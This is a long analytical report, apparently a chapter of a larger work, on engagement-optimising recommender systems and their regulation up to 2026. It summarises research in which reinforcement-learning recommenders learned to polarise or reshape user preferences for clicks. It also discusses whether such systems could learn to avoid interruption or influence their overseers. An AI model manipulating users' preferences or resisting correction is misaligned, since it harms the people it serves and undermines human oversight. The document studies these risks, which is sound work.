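A recommender trained to maximise clicks over many recommendations can gain from changing what people want. Suppose a user clicks on 30% of cooking videos, no matter how many are shown. The same user clicks on 20% of angry political videos at first, but each one shown raises the rate by 5 percentage points, up to a limit of 60%. Over ten recommendations, cooking videos get an average of 3 clicks and political videos get 4.2. A ranker that predicts only the next click keeps choosing cooking, because the rate for political videos stays at 20% if none are shown. A system rewarded for total clicks across all ten recommendations gets more by showing political videos, and it can discover this by trial and error without any concept of what the user wants.

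*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) investigated when a program would act on such an incentive. In one test, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it a whole point in the next round. A learner built to maximise only the current reward should therefore never cooperate, and the plain policy-gradient learner almost never did. The researchers then trained many learners side by side, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation often spread, even though the reward was unchanged, because selection favoured learners that had set themselves up for a good next round. Even without this selection, Q-learning failed the test by cooperating in three of the five runs shown.

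The same selection process made a simulated news recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. Krueger and colleagues built this drift into their simulated users, so they showed that the training method increased it, but not that it would occur on a real site. They also tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none would benefit from its own earlier actions. This largely worked in the simple games but failed in the news simulation.

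Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, found a more deliberate-looking strategy. Their Q-learning program made 30 recommendations to each simulated user from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more partisan, an assumption that loosely follows research on real social media users. The program learned to do three things in order:

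1. It tried centrist and left-wing articles to find out what kind of user it had.
2. It showed left-wing users mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, but which pushed them further left.
3. It spent roughly the second half of the session on left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often.

Right-wing users got the same treatment with the political sides reversed, and centrists, whom the program couldn't polarise, got what they already liked. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a program exploits tampering if it would have learned to make different recommendations had recommendations not affected preferences. That is close to the test in *Discovering Agents*, and this program passes it.

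Q-learning repeatedly settled on polarising people, although a harmless strategy earned similar rewards. That strategy was a crude program that recommended at random for ten turns and then stuck with the most successful source. The result is worrying because it suggests that a learner can end up manipulating users even when manipulation brings little extra reward. However, the simulated world had only five user types and three sources, so it was far simpler than YouTube.

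Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured the cost to users as well as the gain to the platform. They scored each recommender by how engaging its choices were to users as they became, and then by how engaging the same choices would have been to users as they started. A third recommender also received rewards for serving users' original preferences and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations:

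| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Reinforcement learning with the extra rewards | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The ordinary reinforcement learner got the most engagement by moving people towards tastes that made them predictable. It ended up making choices that those people would have valued at about nothing before their tastes changed. The myopic recommender moved people in the same direction, but less far. The third recommender got almost 30% less engagement than the ordinary learner. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company would certainly notice it. They say they chose a setting in which manipulation would increase engagement. Together the three simulations show that standard learning methods can find manipulative strategies where they exist. Whether they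 exist on real platforms depends on how users respond to their feeds.

### Experiments on real feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, compares the posts that Twitter's algorithm put first for 806 users in February 2023 with the most recent posts from accounts those users followed. Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of the recent ones, and 46% attacked the other political side, compared with 38%. Participants said that the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they didn't prefer those posts to the recent ones. The study is good evidence about what engagement ranking selects, but it doesn't show lasting changes in anyone's opinions.

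Experiments during the 2020 US election looked for such changes and mostly found none. Andrew Guess and colleagues, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), studied 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users. For three months, a random group on each platform got a chronological feed and spent much less time there. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content but more from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes, including polarisation, didn't change significantly. In a companion experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, again with no measurable effect on attitudes.

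Facebook was using emergency measures around the election. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in 2024 that these measures temporarily reduced the amount of unreliable news in the standard feed. If so, the experiment compared the chronological feed with a version of Facebook's algorithm that showed less unreliable news than usual.

In a study published in *Science* in November 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues found that reordering people's feeds affected their political feelings. They recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Over ten days, it moved these posts down some participants' feeds and up others'. Seeing fewer of them made people warmer towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point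 scale, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount. The researchers compare this to about three years of average change in American attitudes.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Switching to chronological order changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out, whereas Piccardi and colleagues moved only one kind of post. The participants in 2020 had also probably used algorithmic feeds for years, and three months without one may not undo the effects. Consistent with this, Germain Gauthier and colleagues found in a seven-week experiment on X in 2023, published in *Nature* in 2026, that turning the algorithm on moved users towards more conservative positions on some issues, but turning it off had no comparable effect. This is probably because people kept following the accounts that the algorithm had led them to follow.

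So rankings can change people, at least a little, as the simulations assumed. But none of these field experiments tested whether a program had learned to recommend something *because* it would change people.

### Predictors, learners and the company

Recommenders choose what to show without a person deciding on each item, so they clearly meet the first of the four criteria. It is less clear whether they meet the second. YouTube's watch-time network would make the same estimate for a video even if the site sorted its pages alphabetically, so on its own it is a predictor, like a credit scorecard. The software around it picks the videos with the highest estimates. Together, the network and this software choose videos for their effect, but only on the user's next response. Most rankers deployed before 2020 were predictors of this kind, and their owners retrained them frequently.

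The reinforcement learning systems REINFORCE, SlateQ and Horizon chose outputs for their expected effect on users' later activity, and learned from what users then did. They learned in batches. YouTube's REINFORCE program received new data with a lag of under 24 hours, and Horizon's notification models were retrained daily. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a recommender that also learns only from logs. With daily updates, it makes sense to treat the whole service as learning in use, and on that basis these systems meet the first three criteria.

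Work by Krueger and colleagues makes the distinction between predictors and learners less clear. A company that tries several rankers for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement is also selecting for long-term effects. It could end up with a predictor that makes its users more predictable, even though that predictor only forecasts the next click. The goal-directedness would then come from the company's testing process.

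No published system from this period modelled the possibility that engineers would correct it. The inputs described users, their past behaviour and the available items, but not an engineer's plan to change the weights. Unlike an insulin pump's outputs, a recommender's reach engineers, journalists and legislators, so a program that could represent those people's power over it might learn to influence them through their feeds. YouTube's REINFORCE program had no such representation, and it counted rewards over hours, while a change in company policy or the law takes months or years.

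The companies that ran engagement algorithms resisted reforming them. Facebook's staff doubted the emoji weights from the start, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*, and one warned of more spam, abuse and clickbait. Executives seem to have acted on such concerns only some of the time. According to a 2020 internal memo reported by the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021, Mark Zuckerberg didn't want to extend one proposed fix if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions. Managers had a strong reason to protect the ranking, because the engagement it produced brought in advertising revenue. The software didn't prevent reform, since it ranked posts by the new emoji weights once Facebook lowered them.

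## Which laws reached recommender systems

In the 2010s, recommender systems were mostly unregulated in the United States, where courts protected companies from lawsuits over what their software recommended. Housing law and children's privacy law did apply to parts of these systems, though. The EU and France had rules on explaining rankings, and China had begun to regulate recommendations directly.

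### Section 230 and the 2019 rulings

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook. The statute doesn't mention recommendations, so lawyers could argue about whether it also protected a company whose software put the libel at the top of thousands of feeds.

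Two federal appeals courts sided with the companies in the summer of 2019. In *Force v. Facebook*, American victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their families alleged that Facebook's algorithms had shown Hamas's posts to people likely to be interested in them and had suggested Hamas supporters to one another as friends. Droney (2019) wrote for the majority that publishers have always arranged other people's material and matched it with readers, and that Facebook was still a publisher when it used an algorithm to do so.

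In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, a young man had used the website Experience Project to ask where he could buy heroin. The site emailed him when another user posted in the same group. He bought heroin from that user and died because it contained fentanyl. His mother argued that the site had also steered him towards groups about drugs. According to Justia's *Dyroff v. The Ultimate Software Group* (2019), the court considered the recommendations and notifications "content-neutral tools" to help users communicate.

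One judge in the Facebook case, Katzmann, disagreed (*Force v. Facebook, Inc*, 2019). He compared Facebook to an acquaintance who has read everything a writer has written and keeps phoning with the names of other writers to meet. The acquaintance is acting as a matchmaker, not as the publisher of those writers' books. On this view, a friend suggestion is Facebook's own message, which Section 230 doesn't protect. The argument is stronger for friend suggestions than for feeds, because a site has to put posts in some order, even if only newest first, but doesn't have to introduce users to each other.

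The Supreme Court declined to hear *Force v. Facebook Inc* and *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group Inc* on 18 May 2020, according to SCOTUSblog's pages on the two cases. The lower-court rulings are both pre-2020 rules, but they removed a possible source of liability instead of creating a duty.

Appeals courts have since disagreed. In August 2024, one let a mother sue TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a choking "challenge" that the app had recommended. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech. In February 2025, another ruled for Meta, Facebook's parent company, in a case about the radicalisation of the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston.

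### Housing advertisements on Facebook

Facebook's advertising software is also a recommender system, since it selects which ads each user sees. The advertiser chooses an audience, and an auction then determines who in that audience sees the ad, based partly on how likely each person is to respond.

On 19 March 2019, Facebook settled with several civil rights groups and agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, sex or ZIP code. Nine days later, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged the company with breaking the Fair Housing Act. The charge also covered how Facebook's software delivered ads, which the department alleged could leave out protected groups even if the advertiser wanted to reach everyone.

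A small difference in predicted click rates can keep an advertisement from reaching any women. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women are eligible to see an advertisement, and the advertiser pays for 5,000 views. The software predicts that 1.1% of the men and 1.0% of the women will click. If it shows the advertisement to the people most likely to click, all 5,000 views go to men. The advertiser can then expect 55 clicks, compared with 52.5 from an even split.

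Muhammad Ali and colleagues tested Facebook's real ad delivery system in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) by buying ads with identical target audiences. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% female. Ads for taxi jobs reached a 75% Black audience. The researchers also used images too transparent for people to see but still readable by software. Delivery remained skewed, so at least part of the effect came from Facebook's automatic analysis of the images rather than from users' reactions.

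The Justice Department sued Meta over the same issues in June 2022 and settled the same day. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act but a trivial sum for a company its size. More importantly, the settlement required Meta to build a system that compares the people who see a housing ad with those who were eligible to see it. If half the eligible audience are women but only 35% of the viewers are, the system adjusts Meta's bids in the ad auction to narrow the gap.

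Fair housing law therefore did more than any other pre-2020 rule to change what an American company's software optimised, but the change took until 2022 and affected only certain advertisements. An ordinary News Feed post has no eligible audience to compare with its viewers, and no civil rights statute prohibits showing more angry posts to one group than another.

### Privacy, shop rankings and elections

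In September 2019, Google and YouTube paid $170 million to settle claims by the Federal Trade Commission and New York's attorney general that YouTube had tracked viewers of children's channels without parental consent to target advertising. YouTube agreed to have creators label videos made for children, and it stopped showing personalised advertisements on them. However, the children's privacy rules allowed a site to use the same kind of tracking data to personalise its own content, so they didn't forbid YouTube from choosing the next cartoon to keep a child watching.

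The effects test in Article 22 of the GDPR excludes most targeted advertising. The Article 29 Working Party gave the example of an advertisement for a mainstream fashion shop aimed at women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels area. It thought regularly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty might meet the test. The test is hard to apply to social media feeds because one angry post has hardly any effect on a reader, and any harm comes from seeing thousands of them.

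The EU's 2019 regulation on fairness for business users of online platforms, which applied from July 2020, requires platforms to explain their rankings. A booking website, for example, has to tell hotels which main factors determine their position in its results, why some factors matter more than others, and whether hotels can pay to move up. It doesn't have to publish its algorithm. A consumer law that the EU adopted in November 2019 requires online marketplaces to give shoppers a similar explanation of search results. Neither law limits how the website ranks hotels, so it can put the ones that earn it the highest commission first if it explains this.

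Under France's December 2018 law against the manipulation of information, large platforms that use algorithms to recommend content on matters of public debate must publish statistics on how people reached it. If 200,000 people read an article, for example, the figures could show that 50,000 opened it directly, 30,000 found it through the site's search, and 120,000 followed a recommendation. In the three months before a national election, platforms must also disclose who paid to promote such content. The statistics would help researchers measure a recommender's influence, but the law doesn't limit that influence.

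### China's early rules

China's E-Commerce Law took effect in January 2019. Under Article 18, a shopping site that tailors search results to a customer's interests or buying habits must also offer results that aren't based on personal traits. A company that breaks this rule can be fined up to 500,000 yuan. The article created an early legal right to see unpersonalised results, but it covered shopping and not news or videos.

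The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued broader content rules on 15 December 2019, which took effect in March 2020. Platforms that personalise recommendations must build models that comply with the state's content standards, which ban some material, discourage sensational headlines and encourage "positive" stories. The platforms must also let users make their own choices and staff intervene manually.

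Manual intervention is a stop control, and no other pre-2020 rule on recommenders required one. But the requirement was largely meant for censorship, and a video app could comply while still choosing among approved videos by predicted watch time.

### American bills and the missing duty

Two Senate bills introduced in 2019 would have regulated engagement features directly, but neither became law. Senator Josh Hawley's SMART Act, introduced in July, would have banned infinite scroll and most autoplay, and limited people to 30 minutes a day on each platform unless they changed the setting. Senator John Thune's Filter Bubble Transparency Act, introduced in October, would have made large platforms offer a version that ranked content using no personal data except what users had knowingly supplied for that purpose.

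If Facebook had decided in 2019 to double the points for a comment in its News Feed formula, it would have needed lawful grounds to use people's data in Europe, and in France it would have had to publish statistics on any effect on views. But no rule in the United States or Europe required it to show that the new formula was good for users, or even to find out how it affected them. The SMART Act wouldn't have changed this, because it targeted features around the ranking rather than the ranking itself.

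### New duties in China, Europe and the states

China was the first to come close to such a duty. Its rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, forbid companies to use models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. The rules let users turn off personalised recommendations and delete the tags that describe their interests. Services that can influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the regulator. The addiction ban addresses what a model is built to achieve, but it doesn't specify a measure, such as watch time, for judging one. Fines under the rules themselves are capped at 100,000 yuan, or about $16,000 at the time.

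The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since August 2023, the first of these platforms have had to assess systemic risks every year, including the risks their recommender systems pose to elections, children, and mental health. They must take reasonable and effective measures against those risks, which can include changing the algorithm, and must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep their choice of a feed without profiling, because Facebook and Instagram kept switching people back to the personalised feed.

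A feed can optimise for engagement without profiling anyone, for example by showing every user the ten videos with the longest average watch time. American state laws on feeds for minors have the same weakness. California's 2024 law bans "addictive feeds" for children unless a parent consents, but it defines these mainly as feeds that select content using information about the user or their device. A federal appeals court let most of the law take effect in September 2025, and platforms must start checking users' ages in 2027. New York passed a similar law in 2024, which takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules.

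These laws probably reduce engagement, since personal data make predictions more accurate. But the DSA's risk assessments are more direct, because they require a company to consider how its ranking affects people, whatever data it uses.

### The verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

Thousands of American lawsuits now allege that social media companies designed their products to be addictive. The plaintiffs try to avoid Section 230 by suing over features such as infinite scroll instead of particular posts. In November 2023, the federal judge overseeing many of the cases let claims about weak parental controls and age checks proceed, but ruled that Section 230 barred product-liability claims about endless feeds and algorithms that promote addictive use.

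A state court in Los Angeles held the first trial of an individual's claim. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman called Kaley, said using social media as a child had caused her anxiety, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial. On 25 March 2026, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous, and failed to warn users (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). It held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%.

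The damages came to $6 million, half of it compensation. Meta responded that teenagers' mental health is complex and "cannot be linked to a single app", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (2026). This is a reasonable point about teenagers in general, and one jury's view of one person's history can't settle how often feeds cause harm. But the finding that the companies knew of the danger is about their conduct and is less specific to Kaley, so it matters more for the other cases.

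The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), but both companies appealed in July 2026 (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026), so it isn't final. It also doesn't bind the juries in more than 1,500 similar cases.

A New Mexico jury found on 24 March 2026 that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and failed to protect children from sexual predators. The New Republic's *Meta Caves With $17 Billion Settlement in Social Media Addiction Case* reports that Meta must pay $375 million in penalties, create a $567 million fund for harms to children, and limit how minors interact with the app.

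### Meta's settlement with the states

A larger case, brought by a coalition of states, went to trial in federal court in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled it eight days later. The coalition included 51 attorneys general, according to the California Attorney General. Texas reached a separate agreement (American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026)). Meta denied any liability. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) sets out the main changes for teenagers:

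| Feature | What Meta must do | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Stop access after two hours across its platforms | Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count, and a parent can relax the limit |
| Night | Block access from midnight to 6 a.m. | Messaging still works |
| Like counts | Hide them by default | A parent can restore them |
| Feed | Offer a chronological feed of accounts the teenager follows, and repeat the offer every 90 days | The teenager can decline, unless a parent has chosen it |
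| Autoplay | Provide an easy way to turn it off | It can stay on unless a parent objects |

The judge entered the settlement on 26 August. Meta must offer the chronological feed by late December 2026 and make the broader product changes by late February 2027. It must pay about $12.2 billion over ten years, and up to $17.2 billion if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar limits and other conditions are met. Similar limits across the industry would also cut teenagers' time to one hour per app. Lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue.

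In *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine*, Kopp (2026) of the campaign group Center for Digital Democracy argues that the deal leaves alone the business model that produced these features. Kopp calculates that the payments cost Meta about ten days' profit a year. The criticism is fair with regard to ranking. A teenager who used to spend five hours a day on Instagram will see much less of it, but the software can still fill the remaining two hours with whatever holds attention best.

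The exception for long videos could affect what a recommender learns. Suppose Meta rewarded a reinforcement learning system for a teenager's total viewing time each day. Short videos could add at most two hours to that total, while long ones could add more, so the system could learn to promote long videos early in the day. The settlement bars Meta from suggesting long videos once a teenager reaches the limit, but that wouldn't prevent the system from promoting them earlier.

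### Europe's cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, has begun to challenge the ranking itself. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender broke the law (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It made a similar finding against Meta's Facebook and Instagram on 10 July. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, puts Meta's maximum fine at $12 billion, or 6% of its annual revenue.

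Both cases were still open in September, when 52 members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to act faster. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had reached its preliminary conclusions in two years, while the American case took three (Eunews, 2026). He added that neither company had offered anything satisfactory enough to close its case.

In November 2026, the Commission made another preliminary finding against TikTok, over "rabbit holes" in its For You feed. The Commission is concerned that someone who watches videos about sadness or weight loss gets more and more of them. TikTok has a "not interested" button, but the Commission believes the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to the button.

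A feed might give a video one point for each second the user will probably watch, and subtract 10 points if the user has pressed a button to reject similar videos. For a user who has rejected weight-loss videos, another one with a forecast of 35 seconds would score 25. It would still rank above a cooking video with a forecast of 20 seconds, which would score 20.

Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* reports that the Commission's suggestions include relying more on users' stated preferences and disabling viewing time as a signal. This is much closer to regulating what a recommender system optimizes for than anything before 2020. But without viewing time, TikTok could still rank by predicted likes or comments, so the Commission's suggestion to test the algorithm regularly may matter more. TikTok can still respond to the finding, and the Commission must consult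 the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, before adopting a final decision.

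## How many of the covered systems were agents

Most of the automated systems that pre-2020 rules covered were not agents. The table shows the answers to the four questions for each kind of system as of the end of 2019, with a reason wherever an answer is open to dispute. Article 22 of the GDPR has no row because it covers any program that makes a significant decision about someone by itself.

| Kind of system | Acts without a person deciding | Chooses outputs for their effects | Learns from effects in use | Represents and influences its correction | Why an answer is disputed |
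|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scorecard | Sometimes | No | No | No | In the EU, the score itself can count as the decision |
| Diagnostic software such as IDx-DR | Yes | No | No | No | It decides the diagnosis but not the treatment |
| Facial recognition | Sometimes | No | No | No | An officer checks some matches, but a door can open by itself |
| Criminal risk score | Mostly no | No | No | No | A prisoner's PATTERN category has automatic consequences |
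| Benefits software such as MiDAS | Yes | No | No | No | |
| Scores for teachers and job applicants | Mostly no | No | No | No | Houston officials were under pressure to follow the score |
| Insulin pump | Yes | Disputed | Mostly no | No | Control-IQ forecasts glucose but applies fixed rules to the forecast |
| Cruise control and lane keeping | Yes | No | No | No | |
| Planner in an automated car | Yes | Yes | No | No | It adapts only to changes its model can represent |
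| Fixed-rule trading program | Yes | No | No | No | |
| Cost-minimising trading program | Yes | Yes | No | No | It stops adapting once it has set the schedule |
| Trading program trained by reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No | A bank can lock the program after training |
| Phalanx gun | Yes | No | No | No | It corrects its aim, but by a fixed procedure |
| Predictive recommender | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | No | It aims only at the next response, and learns only when its owner retrains it |
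| Reinforcement learning recommender | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The third answer treats daily updates as part of the system |

Four of the 15 kinds clearly choose their outputs for their effects, and two more arguably do. The exact fraction means little because it depends on how finely the systems are divided. Merging the three kinds of trading program, for instance, would leave three clear cases out of 13. But however the systems are divided, none has a "yes" in the column on correction, so corrigibility in the 2015 sense wasn't a substantive requirement for any of them. Interruptibility was relevant to a few, since a recommender or trading program that kept learning could, like the warehouse robot, have learned to avoid interruptions.

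### A count of federal uses

The table gives a naval gun the same weight as a scoring method that lenders use widely. A count of systems in use would be more informative, and the best one available covers the US federal government. For *Government by Algorithm* (2020), Engstrom, Ho and colleagues searched public sources between January and August 2019 for machine learning at 142 of the largest federal agencies. They found 157 uses at 64 agencies. Only 53 were fully deployed, and most of the others were plans or pilots.

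Nearly 71% of the uses relied on supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers. This figure leaves out uses that mixed methods. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, trained a model on past company filings to predict which companies might be manipulating their accounts. The output was a score, like a credit score, and staff examined the results.

The appendix to the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Government by Algorithm* lists the codes for each use's method: classification, regression, structured prediction (such as chatbots), clustering, dimensionality reduction, robotics, or not applicable. Reinforcement learning has no code, which suggests the researchers came across little of it but also means the inventory can't show how much there was. The Federal Highway Administration does include reinforcement learning in its list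 of AI methods, and describes it as training an agent to achieve a goal by trial and error.

The 71% also doesn't measure the share of uses that weren't agents, because "supervised" describes how a model learned, not what the software around it does. An automated car can use supervised networks to recognise cyclists and still choose its path as an agent would. Of the seven case studies by Engstrom and colleagues, the Postal Service's pilot of autonomous vehicles is the most obvious candidate for an agent. For 61% of the uses, public documents gave too little detail to establish precisely which methods the agency used.

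The inventory's scope is a bigger problem. It counts only systems the government itself uses, and it excludes military and intelligence agencies. That leaves out the private systems that agencies regulate, such as Engstrom and colleagues' examples of high-frequency trading algorithms and autonomous vehicles. These exclusions remove most of the places where one would look for agents. On the other hand, the inventory also omits rule-based software, so a federal version of MiDAS wouldn't appear in it. The inventory is decent evidence that civilian agencies mainly used predictors, but it can't be used to estimate what share of all regulated systems were agents.

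Later counts have some of the same gaps. A December 2020 executive order required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, but only those that are neither classified nor sensitive (Fu, 2023).

### Where the detailed rules were

The Law Library of Congress's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Selected Jurisdictions* (January 2019) surveyed rules rather than systems. It found that regulation was most advanced for automated vehicles, particularly for their testing.

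Countries with rules for tests on public roads generally required a human driver in the car who could take over. The Netherlands and Lithuania had passed laws that allowed experiments without one. Spain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates could authorise such tests case by case. New Zealand law did not specifically require a vehicle to have a driver, but nobody had formally asked to test there. Some countries also required insurance, accident recorders, or the sharing of certain data with the government.

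Few kinds of covered systems were goal-directed, but those few were subject to some of the most detailed rules. Rules for trading programs, for example, required order limits, stress tests and kill functionality.

Cars and trading programs probably had detailed rules because they can do a lot of damage before a person has time to react, not because they were agents. The same is true of insulin pumps and the Phalanx gun, which also had detailed rules even though they are better described as controllers. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning fit this explanation too. They are the only kind in the table with three clear yeses, but a single recommendation rarely does much harm, and American and European rules barely addressed what these systems optimised.

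South Korea's 2008 act on the "intelligent robot industry" achieved much less than the vehicle rules. It authorised the government to issue a charter of robot ethics, but more than ten years later the Law Library of Congress found no sign that the government had issued one.

### Definitions written for agents

Anyone who read only the official definitions of AI from 2018 and 2019 would expect the rules to be full of agents.

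Section 238(g) of the US defence act for 2019 has five alternative definitions of AI, and a system needs to meet only one. The last, which Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* reproduces, covers systems "designed to act rationally", including software agents and robots that achieve goals by perceiving, planning and acting. But the first, in Stanford Law School's copy of the text, includes any artificial system that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data, so a machine-learning credit model could qualify. According to CNAS's *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone in AI* (2018), section 238 required the Secretary of Defense to write a strategic plan and coordinate the department's work on AI. It imposed no requirements on lenders or hospitals.

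The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence went further in April 2019, defining AI systems as systems designed by humans that, given a complex goal, perceive their environment, interpret the data, and decide on the best action to achieve it. Bannister and Connolly (2020), in *Administration by algorithm*, quote the rest of the definition, under which such systems can also adapt by analysing how their previous actions affected the environment. This comes very close to the questions about effects and about learning in use. IDx-DR fits the definition only if a diagnosis counts as an action. The group's *A Definition of AI* (2019) includes a disclaimer that the description is "a very crude oversimplification of the state of the art".

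In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The definition doesn't require the system itself to pursue an objective. A credit scorecard therefore qualifies, because its developers set the objective of predicting default and its predictions influence who gets a loan.

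None of these definitions mentions a system's influence over its own correction. The OECD comes closest in the text around its definition, where it recommends safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination" and notes that people may decide to retire a system at any point while it is operating, but it assumes that the system will then stop.

Policy documents didn't typically define AI in terms of goals. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) examined 40 documents by governments, companies and other organisations. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it. In the others, 57% of the definitions compared AI with human thought or behaviour.

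AI researchers, by contrast, tended to emphasise ideal thinking or behaviour, meaning correct reasoning or success at a specified task. Of 18 who wrote their own definitions, 72% did so. That sample is tiny, but in a second survey, of 86 researchers, 66% also considered these more important to AI than a likeness to humans.

However, the researchers didn't treat agency as the defining feature of AI when they classified real products. In the first survey, 80% agreed that automatic number plate readers are AI, and 74% agreed about software that compares booking photos. Only 60% agreed about the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which fits the description of an agent better than the other two.

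Krafft and colleagues recommended the OECD's wording to lawmakers, partly because it covers technology already in use, such as license plate readers. That is a good reason to use it in a law, but it also confirms that mentioning "objectives" in a definition doesn't limit it to agents.

The wording has lasted, and Congress later used the phrase "human-defined objectives" in a statutory definition of AI (available on govinfo). Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) traces nearly all legal definitions of AI to four sources, including the 2019 defence act, the OECD, and the Algorithmic Accountability Act, an American bill that defines automated decision systems by the impact of their decisions instead of their technical capability. The bill's approach is closest to how most pre-2020 rules worked.

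### Is the training process part of the agent?

The answers in the table describe each program as it runs. Including the process that created the program, as Kenton and colleagues often would, changes most of them. If people with high card balances began to repay more reliably, a lender's developers would refit the scorecard and award different points. The scorecard and its developers together adapt to a change in the world, so they could count as an agent. But so could MiDAS and its programmers. If nearly every row gets a yes, the test no longer distinguishes a chess program from a spam filter.

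The objection is right, though, that a company can end up selecting a predictive model for its effects on people, and this can happen in lending as well as in recommendation. Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the normal interest rate and 20% would default at a higher one. Model A predicts a 10% risk, so the lender charges the normal rate. Model B predicts 20%, so the lender charges the higher rate. Both predictions come true. But if the lender compares the forecasts with what each borrower did (1 for default, 0 for repayment), the average squared error is 0.09 for model A and 0.16 for model B. A lender that tried both and kept the more accurate one would choose model A, partly because it makes borrowers easier to predict.

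Here the selection helps borrowers, but it could equally harm people. A regulator who examined only the finished model would miss this, so it makes sense to also examine how a company chooses between models.

The narrower boundary is still more useful for stopping a harmful system. A scorecard's training process consists largely of employees, who can decide not to refit the scorecard or to withdraw it. Somebody has to stop the retraining as well only if it runs without review.

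### Is the company the agent?

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) notes that researchers study corporate boards, and even ant colonies, as agents. The answer to all four questions would be yes for a company, which acts, chooses products for their effect on profit, and learns from sales. Its managers also know that regulators can correct it, and they can hire lawyers and lobbyists to influence whether regulators do so.

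This objection is right that officials and managers, not the software, resisted correction in the cases of Robodebt, COMPAS and Facebook's engagement metric. The law therefore sensibly put its duties on lenders, brokers and manufacturers, because a fine gives managers a reason to change a program.

But the objection doesn't remove the problem, because laws aimed at companies work only if companies can stop their software when they want to. Knight Capital badly wanted to stop its router and still needed 45 minutes, even though the router wasn't concealing its activity. If a program did work against its operators, fining them would make them try harder to stop it but wouldn't give them a way to do so.

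Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also draw on the law of agency, under which one party acts on behalf of another and owes duties such as loyalty and disclosure. This fits a human broker well, but the comparison wouldn't be much help for an AI agent unless the agent could follow such duties. Following them would include telling its operators when something had gone wrong, which is already part of corrigibility.

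### Were stop controls already corrigibility?

Several pre-2020 rules required a way to stop or override a machine, such as kill functionality at trading firms. Lawmakers had therefore arguably been requiring corrigibility for years without calling it that.

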